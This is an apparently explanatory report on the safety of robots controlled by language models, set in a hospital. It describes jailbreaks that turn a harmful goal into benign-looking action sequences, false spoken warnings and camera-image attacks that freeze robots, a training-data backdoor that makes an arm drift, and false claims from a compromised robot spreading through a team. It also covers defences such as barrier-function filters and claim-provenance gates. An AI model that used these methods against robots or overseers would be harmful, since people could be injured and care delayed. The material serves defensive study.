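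In the simplest design, an engineer writes the motion routine and sets limits on parameters such as speed and force, and the language model fills in the values. Other designs let the model propose waypoints, which are positions for the arm or robot to pass through. Limits on each waypoint are not enough, because two points on either side of a bed may both be safe while a straight line between them could run through a patient in the bed.

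The model can also write part of the objective that the optimiser minimises. In *VoxPoser* (2023), an early case, a language model composes three-dimensional maps of the space around a robot arm. The maps give good values to places the arm should reach and bad values to places it should avoid, and a motion planner looks for a path with good values. For example, an order to keep away from a vase becomes a region of bad values around it.

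A small change to an objective can have a large effect. In the earlier example of a trolley in a corridor, the optimiser minimised y² + 4e^(−y²), where y is the path's distance in metres from the trolley's centre. If a patient replaces the trolley and the language model chooses a weight w in place of the 4, a correctly working optimiser picks a path √(ln w) metres from the patient for any w above 1. This distance is 1.18 metres for w = 4 but only 0.43 metres for w = 1.2, and at w = 1 or below the path goes straight through the patient.

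No part of a typical design is certain to catch a harmful motion that comes from an acceptable plan. In the ground robot that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed, no independent component checked what a command meant before it reached the motors. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots that use AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that text-based guardrails alone don't verify whether an action respects the limits of the robot's hardware and surroundings.

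### Harmless actions that add up

A sequence of actions can also cause harm even when every number is sensible, as with the bleach in the coffee cup. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this. Its attack, Blindfold, expresses a harmful goal as a series of ordinary-looking actions. The attacker can type or speak to a robot in a public place and observe the room beforehand, but knows nothing about the model's internals and gets only one attempt.

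The main tests used 187 harmful instructions, a simulated household robot and eight language models. A safeguard based on a language model checked each command and the resulting output. On every model, more than 80% of Blindfold's commands passed these checks. Pass rates for two earlier attacks, BadRobot and POEX, were below 55% on the open models and below 40% on the closed ones.

The researchers also measured how many of the commands that passed went on to produce the intended outcome in the simulator. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that succeeded:

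| Planner and command | Passed the checks | Of those, achieved the outcome | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct request | 27.4% | 26.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, Blindfold | 93.2% | 77.6% | 72% |
| Phi-4-14B, direct request | 29.7% | 12.2% | 4% |
| Phi-4-14B, Blindfold | 98.1% | 46.9% | 46% |

Elsewhere the paper gives execution rates of 60.3% to 74.5% across all eight models, a range that includes neither 77.6% nor 46.9%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the gap between Blindfold and direct requests is too large for this to matter much. At least 85% of commands also passed when the language model controlled the robot through VoxPoser, Code as Policies or a third framework.

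Three further defences had little effect when tried with GPT-4o. A filter for harmful text reduced the pass rate from 93.2% to 86.1%, and a change to the model's word selection reduced it to 88.7%. A formal checker adapted from phone software reduced it the most, to 76.5%.

The most relevant test for motion used a real robot arm with a built-in safe mode that limited speed, acceleration and joint angles. Of 20 harmful instructions, 18 passed the language checks and the arm completed 12. The researchers used a toy in place of the user and water in place of a corrosive liquid, but the model's input described them as real. The researchers also supplied the objects' coordinates. Because the test used only 20 instructions, the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

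Huang, Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that conventional robot limits do not stop such attacks. It is good evidence for the limits they tested, but none of those limits depended on where the user was. A required minimum distance from people might have stopped the arm from touching the toy if the sensors had recognised the toy as a person. It would not have stopped ten of the 20 instructions, which involved damaging objects or invading privacy.

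### Warnings that stop a robot

A defence that stops the robot too easily helps an attacker who only wants to delay the antibiotic. Such an attacker targets availability, the system's ability to work when people need it. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, studied a robot that listens for spoken warnings. The attacker plays short, plausible safety warnings through a hidden loudspeaker or alters the speech-recognition service's text output. The language model cannot tell from the text whether a warning is genuine, so it stops the robot, which is the appropriately cautious response.

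The researchers simulated a home robot with 25 possible actions. At each decision, one of four vision-language models received a generated picture of a room, the task and a transcript of what the microphone had picked up. They counted hard stops separately from all disruptions, which also included calling a human for no reason and spending a turn on acknowledging the warning. The figures below are for the five most effective phrases:

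| Model | Hard stops, audio trusted | All disruptions, audio trusted | Hard stops, told to distrust audio | All disruptions, told to distrust audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.0% | 77.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70.4% | 70.4% | 1.7% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45.0% | 45.0% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.0% | 96.0% | 10.0% | 98.0% |

When told to distrust the audio, Qwen3-VL replaced most of its stops with acknowledgements, so the robot no longer froze but still did no work. According to the paper, the attack itself raised the share of wasted turns by 31.5 percentage points. This implies that Qwen3-VL wasted about two turns in three without an attack, though other passages in the paper give lower figures for that baseline.

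More seriously, the instruction also reduced the models' response to real hazards, with all four responding to fewer than 7% of them. None of the prompt-based defences both prevented the attack and preserved the response to hazards.

Two different warnings caused hard stops more often than the same warning given twice. With GPT-5-Nano, the rates were 96.7% and 69.4%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. This is good engineering when the warnings come from separate sensors, but here both came from one loudspeaker.

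These rates are for well-chosen phrases. When results were pooled across all models and defences, success rates for the 15 phrases ranged from 1.7% to 33.9%. The tests also ended with the model's decision and involved no physical robot. The researchers acknowledge that somebody close enough to place a loudspeaker could instead unplug the robot or stand in its way. The attack is more worrying if it comes through a shared speech-recognition service, because it could then stop a whole fleet.

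The hospital can avoid relying on the language model to judge each shout. A physical emergency button could cut power to the motors directly, while a spoken warning could make the robot slow down and check its own sensors. Suppose robot A slows from 1 m/s to 0.3 m/s whenever it hears a warning. An attacker who plays warnings all along a 60-metre corridor would lengthen the trip from 60 seconds to 200, but the antibiotic would still arrive. Steinberg and Gal recommend similar changes, such as hardware interlocks and voice verification before the text reaches the model, but haven't tested them.

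### Freezing and endless replanning

Altered camera images can also stop a robot. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three vision-language-action models by shifting each colour value in the camera image by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker knew the models' internals but not the user's instruction. An attack succeeded if the model produced the output that ends or suspends its actions.

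The attack's average success rate was 76.2% on four sets of robot-arm tasks, ranging from 59.8% for π0 to 95.4% for OpenVLA. Random noise of the same size had no effect on two of the models and worked 8.3% of the time on OpenVLA. A stopped robot keeps seeing the same scene, so the image can go on working, and staff may think the robot is on standby. But the attacker needs the model's weights and control of the camera image, so these results don't show that a printed picture on a wall would have the same effect.

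An attacker may not need to influence the model. A robot that always tries again will never finish if every plan fails. An attacker could cause this by repeatedly moving a trolley into robot A's path or by sending false feedback that the box is missing. Each new plan may pass every check because the problem is the number of attempts.

A limit on attempts prevents a robot from replanning indefinitely. *DiMuRe* (2026), a system that helps robots recover from failed tasks, allows at most one call to its final replanning stage and at most 32 rounds within that call. A round can start only if at least 40 steps remain in the task's budget. Such systems also need a time limit, because if each round took ten seconds, 32 rounds would keep a nurse waiting for more than five minutes. *DiMuRe*'s cap also doesn't cover model requests made outside the final replanning stage.

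Other attacks make each decision take longer. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) uses text in the camera's view to make the robot's model reason for longer than the task requires. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) separates such attacks from FreezeVLA and false warnings, which stop useful work without increasing computation. An alarm for long computing times could therefore miss a robot that quickly and repeatedly decides to do nothing.

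### Small errors in end-to-end models

In robots without a visible plan, errors too small to notice individually can add up to harmful motion. Many vision-language-action models predict a block of movements at once, and the robot carries out the whole block before it uses a new camera image. If each movement is relative to the last and each is 1 millimetre off in the same direction, the arm ends up 5 centimetres from its intended position after 50 steps.

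*SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses a backdoor to cause this kind of drift as the arm approaches an object, making the arm narrowly miss. The attack altered less than 2% of the training data. In simulation, it succeeded 93.2% of the time, and the model still completed 95.3% of tasks when the trigger was absent. The drift starts and ends smoothly, so it is hard to detect by checking for sudden changes in speed or acceleration.

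### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters, which override unsafe motion commands, use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is zero or positive as long as the robot is safe. To keep robot A at least half a metre from a patient, the hospital could use:

h = distance − 0.5 m

A filter that acted only when h reached zero would brake too late. A barrier function instead limits how quickly h may fall:

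rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The gain γ controls how cautious the filter is. With a gain of 1 per second and a patient who stays still, h falls at exactly the speed of approach, so that speed can't exceed h:

| Distance | h | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

If the language model outputs a speed of 1.2 m/s when the robot is 2 metres from the patient, the filter does not change the command. At 1 metre, it reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s. A robot that started 2 metres away and always drove at the limit would be 1.05 metres from the patient after one second and 0.57 metres away after three, but would never come closer than 0.5 metres.

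The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the inequality. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (2025), which places such a filter below a language-model planner, contrasts this with older methods that push a robot away from obstacles. Those methods can alter the robot's motion even when no safety limit requires it.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) defines h as a control barrier function only if every safe state has an available command that satisfies the inequality. Suppose the patient walks towards the robot at 1 m/s. The robot must stop when they are 1.5 metres apart and back away if the patient comes closer. If there is a wall behind the robot, it cannot back away, so no available command satisfies the inequality.

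A robot also needs strong enough brakes to follow the speed limit in the table. Its deceleration in metres per second squared must be numerically equal to its current speed in metres per second. Robot A, which drives at 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², can just manage this. A robot approaching at 1.5 m/s with the same brakes would exceed the limit, so its designers would need a lower gain or an h that includes speed as well as distance.

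### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis checks whether h could fall below zero at any point during a planned movement. It calculates the reachable set, or every position the robot could occupy given the commands and the possible errors.

Suppose robot A is 2 metres from a patient, and the language model proposes driving 1.2 metres towards them and stopping. The wheels may carry the robot up to 10% too far or too short a distance, and the distance reading may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres, so the robot could stop anywhere from 0.58 to 1.02 metres from the patient. Since h stays above zero throughout, the filter accepts the movement. If the patient might also lean forward by 0.2 metres, the smallest distance falls to 0.38 metres and the filter rejects the movement.

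Hamilton–Jacobi reachability runs the calculation backwards to find every state from which the robot could no longer be sure of keeping h above zero, even with its best response. At 1 m/s, robot A needs half a metre to stop, so at 0.9 metres from a stationary patient it can no longer stop in time. At exactly 1 metre it still can, although the barrier function in the example would have limited it to 0.5 m/s. Reachability can therefore allow faster or closer movement, but it needs a good model of the robot's motion and usually more computation.

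### The case for enforcement near the motors

The best argument for a filter at this level is that it doesn't need to identify why a command is dangerous. A jailbreak, a backdoor, a badly chosen weight and an ordinary mistake all affect the robot through the same motor commands. Like a rule-based plan checker, the filter doesn't read the user's request, but it also works with vision-language-action models that produce no plan to check. Engineers can prove that the distance limit holds even when an attacker fully controls the planner, provided that errors in the robot model and sensors stay within their assumed bounds.

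The proof depends on what the robot senses. If an attacker falsifies the distance reading so that a patient 1 metre away appears 2 metres away, the filter allows 1.5 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. A separate sensor wired directly to the filter would make this attack harder.

A robot can deliver a poisoned drink or the wrong drug without breaking any distance or speed limit, so the hospital still needs its checks on identity and records. A 5-centimetre drift might also stay within those limits yet make the arm drop a glass beside the table.

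The filter can also interfere with the robot's job. Robot A can't put a box in a patient's hands if all its parts must stay half a metre from the patient, so the hospital needs an exception for handovers. An attacker will then try to trigger that exception. Replacing the distance limit with strict limits on speed and force during handovers would be safer than switching protection off. Feng and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, lists how much force, pressure and energy a human body can tolerate.

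Even when the filter works correctly, a person can use it to stop the robot. A visitor who stands half a metre in front of robot A reduces its permitted forward speed to zero. The robot can go around the visitor in a wide corridor but not in a narrow one.

Some researchers want people to be able to set a robot's safety limits in language, for example by telling it to stay away from a wet floor. *From Words to Safety* (2025) uses templates to turn such instructions into limits for a moving robot, while *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains one filter that adapts to the current instruction. This makes filters useful for more kinds of danger, but it also lets language influence a component that was supposed to be immune to it.

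The language model may also write the wrong limit. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) traced every harmful plan that got past the plan checker RoboGuard in its tests to an incorrect formula written by a language model. The same could happen with a formula for distance. The hospital could reduce the risk by letting language add or tighten limits but never remove or loosen them. An attacker could still add enough limits to stop the robot.

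### Tests on language-model robots

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) put a reachability filter between GPT-4o and a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The filter used a model of the robot's motion, learned from data, to check several steps ahead. It was the only method compared in the paper that gave a formal safety guarantee, but it needed more computation than a filter based on reinforcement learning.

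GPT-4o could update its commands at most 1.5 times a second. A hospital robot moving at 1 m/s would cover 67 centimetres between updates, so the filter has to run faster than the language model or approve only commands that remain safe until the next update. Liu and colleagues list the conflict between real-time limits and thorough checks of meaning as an open problem. A distance check can run many times a second, but using a language model to check whether a drink is safe may take longer than the time available.

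In a driving simulation, *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) had a language model write barrier functions. The model wrote different functions for one fixed rule about staying in lane, and the car followed the same path with each. This suggests that the exact form of the function matters little in that system. But all the functions expressed the same requirement, so the result doesn't show what would happen if someone got the model to write a function for a different requirement.

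The Blindfold arm is a more direct test of attacks against active motion limits, and the attacks usually succeeded. The result shows that a hospital can't rely on a robot's built-in safe mode without finding out which quantities it limits. It doesn't refute the case for filters, because the arm's limits were much simpler than a barrier function or a reachable set.

### Analysing the motion

For each action, engineers should list the numbers that the language model can influence and set a range for each. They should also test combinations, because a speed that is safe for an empty arm may be dangerous with a heavy load. If the hospital limits kinetic energy to 0.5 joules, for example, an arm and load of 4 kilograms may move at up to 0.5 m/s, but one of 16 kilograms may move at only 0.25 m/s. When the model writes an objective, engineers should test the paths that result from extreme weights.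 They should also keep the limits that protect people separate from the objective, so that no weight can cancel them.

They then calculate the reachable set for every movement within those ranges, including the time the robot takes to stop. The calculation has to use the worst sensor error and the fastest human movement that the hospital wants to allow for. Engineers can repeat it with a falsified distance to find out how large an error the filter can tolerate. In the 2-metre example, the robot could come within 0.58 metres of the patient, so an extra error of more than 8 centimetres could break the limit.

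Errors can add up even when each step stays within its limit. Engineers should compare the arm's actual position with its intended position over the whole task and decide how often the robot must use a new camera image. With blocks of ten steps instead of 50, the 1-millimetre error in each step would add up to 1 centimetre before the robot could correct it. For sequences of actions, engineers should similarly check the state of the room at the end as well as each movement.

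Finally, engineers have to decide what the robot does after it stops, because it may be blocking a fire door or holding a heavy box above a patient. They should trigger every kind of stop on purpose and record how long the robot takes to recover, whether it puts its load down safely and who can restart it. Feng and colleagues propose similar measures, including how quickly hardware interlocks respond and how often fallback routines succeed after deliberate faults. The hospital should also count how many deliveries still arrive on time while somebody plays false warnings or keeps moving a trolley. It should set a point at which a nurse takes over and carries the antibiotic.

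## Attacks through messages between language-model robots (2024–2026)

A safety filter limits how robot A moves, but A's choice of job may depend on what the other robots tell it. Earlier robot teams exchanged numbers such as positions and bids, and one false bid could win a job for the wrong robot. Language-model robots exchange sentences, so an attacker can also lie about who approved a change, why a job has moved to another robot or whether it is finished. Sentences have no highest or lowest value, so a team can't protect itself by discarding the extremes, as it could with numbers.

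### How language models divide the work

*SMART-LLM* (Kannan, Venkatesh and Min, 2023) uses one language model to plan for a whole team of robots. The model splits an instruction into sub-tasks and compares the skills each sub-task needs with a list of each robot's skills. A robot can do a sub-task alone if it has all the skills needed. If no robot does, the model forms a group. Finally, the model writes a program that sets what each robot does and when.

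The researchers tested the system on 36 simulated household instructions with teams of one to four robots. On tasks where robots had to combine their abilities, the version with GPT-4 had a success rate of 71%. When a fixed rule allocated the same sub-tasks, the rate was 14%, and random allocation never succeeded.

The skill list is an obvious target. Suppose the antibiotic has to travel in a locked drawer and only robot B has one. If an attacker adds "locked drawer" to robot C's list, C passes the test T ⊆ S, and the model can give C the job without making a mistake. The hospital still needs such lists. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* warns that without them, models may assign tasks to robots that are physically incapable of doing them.

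Deleting the drawer from B's list would leave no robot able to do the job. When Kannan and colleagues gave their system tasks that no robot could do, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus produced no allocation, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose unsuitable robots. Obi and colleagues, who developed the plan checker SafePlan, define task allocation so that every task goes either to a robot or to a "reject" option. Rejecting the task is the safer response here, but it leaves the antibiotic in the pharmacy.

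In *RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023), each robot arm has its own language model. The robots discuss a strategy, then produce sub-task plans and waypoints for a motion planner. A false statement in that discussion could therefore affect both a robot's sub-task and its path.

### Four ways to organise a team

Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023) compared four communication designs in *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*. Each design's name starts with C, D or H, for centralised, decentralised or hybrid, followed by MAS, for "multi-agent system".

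| Design | Who plans | Who talks to whom |
|---|---|---|
| CMAS | One central model | The planner sends actions to the robots, which don't talk to one another |
| DMAS | The robots' models, together | Each robot adds a comment and passes the dialogue to the next |
| HMAS-1 | A central model proposes a first plan, and the robots settle the final one | The planner to the robots, then the robots to one another |
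| HMAS-2 | A central model, which revises its plan | Each robot to the planner and back |

Suppose an attacker controls C and wants to keep the antibiotic from reaching Ward 3. Under CMAS, C can't argue for a different plan, but the planner still reads a description of each robot. If C supplies its own description, it can claim to have a locked drawer and be assigned the delivery, and A and B have no chance to object.

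Under DMAS, C could claim that it has already delivered box 12. A repeats this in its own comment, so B reads the claim twice and may treat it as two reports. Both honest robots then move on to other work.

In HMAS-1, C can build on the planner's proposal. If the planner has proposed that A take box 12 to Ward 3, C can say that the ward has approved a handover in room 3.07 instead. This sounds like a detail of the official plan, although it did not come from the planner.

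Under HMAS-2, C can't message A or B, but it can reply to its own assignment by telling the planner that it can't fetch towels because it is already carrying box 12. The planner may then cancel A's trip to the pharmacy, so C can change A's job without sending A a message.

The designs also differ in how well they work. Chen and colleagues ran each design 40 times with GPT-4 in a simulated warehouse. The success rates were 0% for DMAS, 5% for HMAS-1, 15% for CMAS and 62.5% for HMAS-2. The DMAS robots often repeated one another without reaching a decision. HMAS-2 did better partly because robots could point out a coming collision and have the planner correct the plan. The hospital would want to keep that feedback, even though C could use the same channel to lie.

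All four designs included software that checked whether a plan had the right format and used only available actions. All of C's lies would pass this check, since "go to room 3.07" is a valid action for A.

### One compromised robot

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, tested how far unsafe actions could spread through a team when an attacker talked to one robot. The study, accepted for the IJCAI-ECAI 2026 conference, used peer dialogue in three simulated settings: robots patrolling a warehouse, robots with cameras in a hospital, and robots escorting dangerous cargo. The attacker, who knew nothing about the models' internals, first got the exposed robot to adopt a message and pass it on, then asked for unsafe actions in stages.

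Across the tests, the researchers logged 832 unsafe events, such as a robot leaving its patrol zone. The exposed robot triggered 320 of them directly, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the other 512 (61.5%). The message had made at least three hops in 368 cases and at least five in 86. A guard that monitored only the exposed robot would have missed what triggered most of the events.

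The researchers also measured how well the exposed robot resisted direct harmful requests. On the warehouse patrol, GPT-5.1 had a perfect security score of 100. Once the attack began, it still carried out 77% of the attacker's inputs that it had accepted, and its infectiousness score was 0.62. This score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when more robots misbehave or when the message reaches them through several others, so it isn't the share of robots affected. A planner can therefore refuse direct harmful requests well and still fail to keep its team safe.

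The study's stealth score, which requires more caution to interpret, is the number of messages between robots divided by all messages, including the attacker's. With Kimi K2 on the escort task, the score was 0.81, so robots sent about 81 messages for every 19 from the attacker. The score rises when robots send each other more messages, even if a dispatcher reads the whole log and notices the attack at once.

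### Outsiders and insiders

*When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) extended this work with a second kind of attacker and two more designs. The outsider can still only speak or type to one exposed robot, while the new attacker, an insider, controls a robot in the team and can send messages in its name. In the terms of the survey by Liu and colleagues, the outsider's entry point is the user's command and the insider's is the communication between robots, so better screening of commands would help only against the outsider.

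The language models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. DMAS ran the three original tasks, and HMAS-1 and HMAS-2 ran two new ones. In the first new task, six robot dogs and three drones carried out a patrol. In the second, eight robot dogs had to match items with suitable carriers and approve each handover.

For each task, the researchers listed the possible violations in advance and called them unsafe action slots. On the patrol with drones, there were nine slots, one for each robot. Averaging the published counts over the three models gives the share of slots that the attacks reached when the robots' prompts included safety rules:

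| Design and task | Outsider | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| DMAS, warehouse patrol | 70% | 85% |
| DMAS, hospital | 51% | 93% |
| DMAS, escort | 64% | 71% |
| HMAS-1, patrol with drones | 88% | 40% |
| HMAS-1, item matching | 23% | 37% |
| HMAS-2, patrol with drones | 14% | 25% |
| HMAS-2, item matching | 18% | 27% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that DMAS is the most exposed design and HMAS-2 the least. The comparison with DMAS is weak because DMAS never ran the same tasks as the other two. HMAS-1 and HMAS-2 both ran the patrol and item-matching tasks. On the patrol, the outsider's share fell from 88% in HMAS-1 to 14% in HMAS-2, where robots had to go through the planner. On item matching, the two designs were only about five percentage points apart. Robots in that task had to inspect items and carriers before a handover, which may have protected both designs.

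An insider usually did more damage than an outsider, and did it sooner. With safety rules in the prompts, unsafe actions reached their widest extent after an average of 21.7 rounds for insiders and 38.9 for outsiders, where a round is one message from the attacker to the exposed robot or from one robot to another. The HMAS-1 patrol was an exception. With GPT-4o, the outsider reached 6.2 of nine slots on average, while the insider reached none of the eight that remained after excluding its own robot. This may be because the exposed robot put the outsider's claim into its own words, whereas the insider sent text that the attacker had prepared, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

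Huang and colleagues left CMAS out because its robots don't talk to one another, so a claim can't spread between them. That is sensible for a study of spreading messages, but it leaves a hospital choosing a design without results for a central planner. Such a planner still depends on reports about the robots and the building, and one false report could change every robot's job in a single step. The HMAS-2 results suggest that planners act on false feedback, but don't show how often a planner without feedback would go wrong.

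### What the headline figures divide by

The extension's abstract gives four success rates, which look comparable but have different denominators.

| Figure | What it counts | What it divides by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.7% endorsement, DMAS | Attacks in which the exposed robot passed on the claim and another robot took it up | All attempted attacks | Outsider, no safety rules |
| 100% activation, DMAS | Attacks in which a follow-up caused an unsafe action or further spread | Endorsed attacks that had a follow-up | Outsider, with or without safety rules |
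| 97.8% unsafe-action success, HMAS-1 | Slots reached | All slots in the repeated runs | Outsider, patrol with drones |
| 88.3% of slots, HMAS-2 | Slots reached | 12 slots in each of five runs | Outsider, item matching, GPT-3.5-Turbo, no safety rules |

The endorsement rate was 92.9% with safety rules, so the rules made little difference at that stage. Forwarding the claim was enough to count as activation, so the 100% activation rate doesn't mean that every robot did something dangerous. In the DMAS hospital test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the outsider reached only two of the five slots on average.

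The 97.8% figure matches two sets of results. With safety rules, the attack reached 44 of 45 slots each with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen3. Without them, it reached 132 of 135 slots across all three models. Both sets of results come from the task on which HMAS-1 did worst.

The 88.3% is 53 of 60 slots, and it depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Safety rules reduced it to 23 slots. With GPT-4o, the same attack reached four slots without safety rules and one with them. On this task, a false report or an improper approval could also count as a slot, so the robots could fail the test without moving anything.

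All the published rates come from simulation. Huang and colleagues say that larger teams of real robots still need testing, since real sensors, network delays and people could change the outcome.

### Why a teammate's word gets through

Suppose a visitor orders robot A to leave box 12 in room 3.07, and A refuses. The visitor then tells A that the ward has moved its handovers to room 3.07. If A passes this on to robot B as a status update, the message doesn't show that the claim came from the visitor.

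Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a trusted program to use its authority on their behalf. Robot A has authority because other robots treat its reports as true. Robot B receives only a claim, so it has no request to refuse. Its instructions probably also tell it to cooperate with the team, and it would be useless if it ignored its teammates.

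Safety rules in the prompt mainly help with the first step. In the extension, adding them raised the robots' average security score from 65.5 to 91.4 out of 100. Even with the rules, Qwen3 robots on the warehouse patrol still reached 5.6 of 6 unsafe action slots. The rules help a robot recognise a forbidden order, but B can't tell from them whether the ward has really moved its handovers.

This explanation fits the results, but the evidence is indirect. The direct requests and the attacks differed in wording and number of attempts, as well as in the sender. A cleaner test would give B the same sentence twice, once from a user and once from A, and compare its responses.

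Signatures wouldn't help, because A's signature on the update would be genuine.

### The provenance gate

Huang and colleagues therefore propose checking the claim as well as the sender. Their Claim Provenance and Verification Gate is software that sits between the sender and the receiver's language model, or in front of the central planner in HMAS-2. It handles each message in five steps:

1. It intercepts the message and reads its metadata.
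2. It identifies the type of claim, such as a completed job, a cleared area or an approval.
3. It looks for supporting evidence, such as a local inspection or a verified record from the planner.
4. It labels the claim verified, contradictory, unverified or in need of a local check.
5. It delivers a verified message unchanged and puts a warning in front of any other.

The warning marks the message as inconclusive evidence. If C announces that Ward 3 has approved a handover in room 3.07 and the gate finds no such approval, it delivers the message with a warning. A, the receiver, then decides what to do.

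The researchers tested the gate with Qwen3 and safety rules in the prompts, on one task per design and with three runs in each condition:

| Design and attacker | Violation rate | Slots reached in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DMAS, outsider | 93.3% → 44.4% | 16 → 8 |
| DMAS, insider | 100% → 55.6% | 15 → 10 |
| HMAS-1, outsider | 87.5% → 37.5% | 21 → 9 |
| HMAS-1, insider | 66.7% → 54.2% | 16 → 13 |
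| HMAS-2, outsider | 33.3% → 11.1% | 6 → 2 |
| HMAS-2, insider | 38.9% → 16.7% | 7 → 3 |

The overall fall from 70.0% to 36.6% is in the unweighted average of the six violation rates. All six fell, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but three runs are too few to estimate the size of any single drop reliably.

The gate helped least against the insider in HMAS-1. It marked 105 of the 144 messages there as needing a local check, but the attack still reached 13 slots. After a warning, the same kind of model the attacker is trying to mislead still makes the decision. The hospital could also have software block "hand over box 12" until the approval is verified. An attacker could then delay the delivery but couldn't redirect it with an unsupported message.

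Frequent warnings may also lose their effect. In HMAS-2, the gate verified none of the 103 messages it examined, so every one reached the planner with a warning. The published comparison covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how many honest reports would receive a warning or how much normal work would slow down. If an honest robot's report that a corridor has flooded looks the same as C's false report, the planner may ignore both or accept both.

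The gate is also no more reliable than the evidence it uses. If a map wrongly lists a storeroom as Ward 3, the gate could accept a false claim that matches the map. Huang and colleagues do not report testing the gate against an attacker who knows about it and chooses claims that false records would support.

The results also show why counting repeated claims can mislead. Against the outsider in DMAS, the share of cases in which other robots' messages matched the attacker's claim rose from 44.4% to 50.0% with the gate, even though violations fell by half. The researchers suggest that robots repeated the claim but added, appropriately, that nobody had verified it.

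### Keeping each robot's context separate

A language model's context is all the text it receives before it answers. In DMAS, each comment joins the context of the robots that speak later, so C's lie can influence several models even if no robot deliberately forwards it. Context isolation gives each robot only the text it needs for its own job.

The hospital could start by replacing the robots' free conversation with short forms that have fields for the sender, the type of claim, the object, the place, the time and the evidence. C could still fill in a false place, but it couldn't add a paragraph of instructions. The software would send each form only to the robots whose jobs depend on it and delete it from their contexts when the job ends. It would also keep the operator's rules in a separate part of the context that no robot can write to.

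Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that removing old dialogue need not harm the team's work, though they removed it to save space and didn't study attacks. In the warehouse, HMAS-2 succeeded in 62.5% of runs when the models received only past states and actions, and in 52.5% when they also received the full dialogue. With no history at all, success fell to 45%, and on a lifting task it fell from 100% to zero, so the robots evidently need some record of what happened.

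Isolation has a drawback, because robots can't contradict a claim they don't hear. If C tells only the planner that it is carrying box 12, A may be next to the box in the pharmacy without knowing that its report matters. The software should therefore send each important claim to at least one robot or sensor that could disprove it. It also has to keep the original source when a robot passes a claim on. Otherwise A can tidy up the visitor's story and pass it on as its own report.

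### Searching for harmful messages automatically

Semantic attacks use well-formed messages that cause harm through the false claims they make. People who write test messages by hand will miss some attacks that work, but a program can search for them. Navigation is a good place to start because a simulator records every robot's position, so it can detect a robot in the wrong zone without a person or another language model checking the result.

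Suppose each of the hospital's three robots can send five types of false claim about 20 places at ten different times, for a total of 3,000 possible claims. At one minute per simulation, one computer could test them all in 50 hours. Testing all of the roughly 4.5 million pairs would take more than eight years, so the program has to keep the most damaging claims, vary them and test again. Once it finds a harmful pair, it can remove one part at a time to find the smallest false message that still causes harm.

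The attack program in the first study by Huang and colleagues automates part of this by choosing which robot to target next and retrying up to a fixed limit, but it uses prompts that people prepared. The study also compares attacks with a single score that combines obedience, infectiousness and stealth, and a search program could try to maximise that score. A hospital would do better to score attacks by the wrong and late deliveries they cause, because a search that rewards stealth as the study defines it might only find ways to make the robots send needless messages.

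A real attacker would also have to learn how the team communicates. The extension assumes that the outsider knows the general design. It leaves for future work an attacker who works out the links between robots by questioning one of them. The hospital's testers already know these links, so their search should find weaknesses faster than an outsider could. If the search finds none, that result applies only to the types of claim on its list.

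### Tracing what robots may claim

Multi-robot trust is one of the areas that the survey by Liu and colleagues describes as comparatively underexplored, and they recommend that designers assume by default that a team contains Byzantine robots. For the hospital, this means deciding in advance who may make each kind of claim and what another robot needs before acting on it:

| Claim | Who may make it | Evidence needed |
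|---|---|---|
| "C has a locked drawer" | The equipment register | An entry that C can't edit |
| "Box 12 has arrived" | The robot carrying it | A scan at the bedside |
| "The east corridor is clear" | A robot that has just been there | The receiver's own sensors as it enters |
| "Ward 3 has moved its handovers" | Ward staff | A signed change in the order system |
| "B can't finish its job" | B or the dispatcher | B's status log, or no contact for a set time |

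Claims also need a time limit. A corridor that was clear ten minutes ago may now have a bed in it, and an approval given yesterday may not apply to the box being moved today. Huang and colleagues recommend recording how recent a claim is, along with its source, evidence and scope.

Engineers can then plant one false claim at each robot and should use the logs to record which robots receive it, repeat it, change their plans or act on it. A rough calculation shows whether a claim is likely to keep spreading. If every robot that believes the claim tells three others, and each of those has a 50% chance of believing it, one believer produces 1.5 new ones on average and the claim can spread through a large fleet. If a gate cuts that chance to 30%, the average falls to 0.9 and the claim will usually die out. In a fleet of three, the claim may reach every robot before it dies out, so the hospital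 has to rely on checks at the first hop.

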